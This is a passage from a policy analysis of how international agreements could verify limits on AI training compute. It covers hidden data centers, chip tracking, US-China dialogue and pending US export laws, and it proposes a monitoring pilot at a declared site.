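The research group Epoch AI has used satellite images, permits and company documents to catalog large AI data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The catalog covers only large sites, so the other 85 percent are not necessarily hidden. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If these chips matched those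 at the example site, they could fill 100 secret sites of 10,000 accelerators, and each site could perform 10^26 operations in 289 days.

Better algorithms make this problem worse, because an agreement then has to lower its limit to keep preventing the same models, and smaller sites can break the lower limit. The table shows the smallest site that could reach each limit within a year, assuming the example site's speed and about one kilowatt per accelerator. The four proposals in the comparison that would ban runs above a fixed size set limits within the range in the table.

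| Limit on one run | Accelerators needed | Power | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 79,000 | 79 MW | Satellites should find it unless the owner hides it |
| 10^26 operations | 7,900 | 8 MW | Just below the reliable range |
| 10^25 operations | 790 | 0.8 MW | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
| 10^24 operations | 79 | 0.08 MW | Fits in a container |

A lower limit also creates more work at known sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If only 10,000 of the latter held AI chips, checking 300 chips at each would take three million checks. That would be expensive, but the method would still work. The search for hidden sites, however, would eventually fail as the limit fell, because they would look like other buildings.

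The most promising remedy is to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. An agreement could do this by using bottlenecks in the supply chain. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. If new chips were tracked, investigators would have to search only for chips made before the agreement. Those chips would age, but they would stay dangerous for longer if dangerous AI systems came to need less compute.

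### What governments and companies have agreed

As of early December 2026, none of the main arrangements, in force or pending, lets the United States and China inspect each other's AI chips or approve each other's training runs.

| Arrangement | Status | Inspection rights over compute | Approval rights over compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China AI dialogue | Agreed in September | None | None |
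| White House accord | Voluntary | None for governments; outside auditors review company controls | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by two companies | Only what each company allows | None |
| Chip Security Act | In the pending defense bill | Possible audits of exported chips | None |
| AI Overwatch Act | In the pending defense bill | None | Congress could block some chip exports |
| Commerce Department rule on rented compute | In force | Data centers must identify certain users | The department licenses some uses abroad |

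China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promised another exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gave November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* later reported that the two sides had agreed on November 27.

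The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. His remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* included no way to verify this.

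Even the incident channel needs more work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

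Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord of September 29. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such evaluators could gain useful experience with confidential inspections. But the companies invite them, and a foreign government has little reason to rely on their conclusions.

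American export law comes closer to creating enforceable rights. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) cites people familiar with the talks who said that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defense bill. The last approval came on December 3, but Congress still had to pass the bill.

The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have location tracking or inventory monitoring. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March, which includes periodic on-site audits among several methods the Commerce Department could choose. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits may be predictable, which would give smugglers time to prepare. The audits would also let American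 officials check exported chips without giving other countries any right to check chips in the United States.

Chip-tracking technology seems to be closer than the industry first suggested. In March, a trade group that includes Nvidia called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can report the chips' location for American audits, Eastland reports. This may help catch smugglers, but a rival state is unlikely to accept a tracking program controlled by an American company.

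The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced in the House, would give Congress 30 days' notice before the Commerce Department approved certain chip exports to China. Congress could block a license by passing a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). That would add a second approver for the sale only, and the chips would need no further permission once delivered.

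The Commerce Department's rule on rented computing power, in force since November 19, goes further because it may require a data center abroad to get a license if it starts supplying a Chinese company with significant computing power from covered chips it already has. The license governs how the chips are used, but a single government grants it, and the chips will keep running without it.

### A pilot now or secure chips later

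A first pilot could run at one declared civilian site whose owner volunteers. Inspectors would count and seal all the chips, and engineers would install taps on ten pods, or 2,560 accelerators. The auditing environment would handle no real secrets at first. At $40,000 per accelerator, the monitored pods would cost about $102 million, so the 10 percent target would allow roughly $10 million for equipment. Development costs would be extra, and the organizers should report them separately because later sites would not pay them again.

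The pilot could measure several quantities that are now assumed, including how often honest faults occur (which a fault allowance depends on), how much traffic the taps must record and how long installation takes. A successful pilot would still be weak evidence of security against a state, because a government that discovered a flaw might keep it secret until a real agreement was in force. The pilot would also provide no information about hidden sites.

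The argument for waiting for secure chips is that they could stop a forbidden run, while taps can only provide evidence of one, and that they might require fewer foreign inspectors. But every year of delay adds chips without these protections to the world's stock, and early secure chips would probably need inspections anyway.

It is therefore better to start with the pilot, as long as chip designers work on licensing at the same time. Allied countries could organize one soonest, but their inspectors would have little reason to attack the system or suspect each other. A more demanding version would pair one site in the United States with one in China, each inspected by the other country under the same rules. The two governments could raise such a pilot in their existing dialogue, though it would go well beyond the exchanges they have announced.
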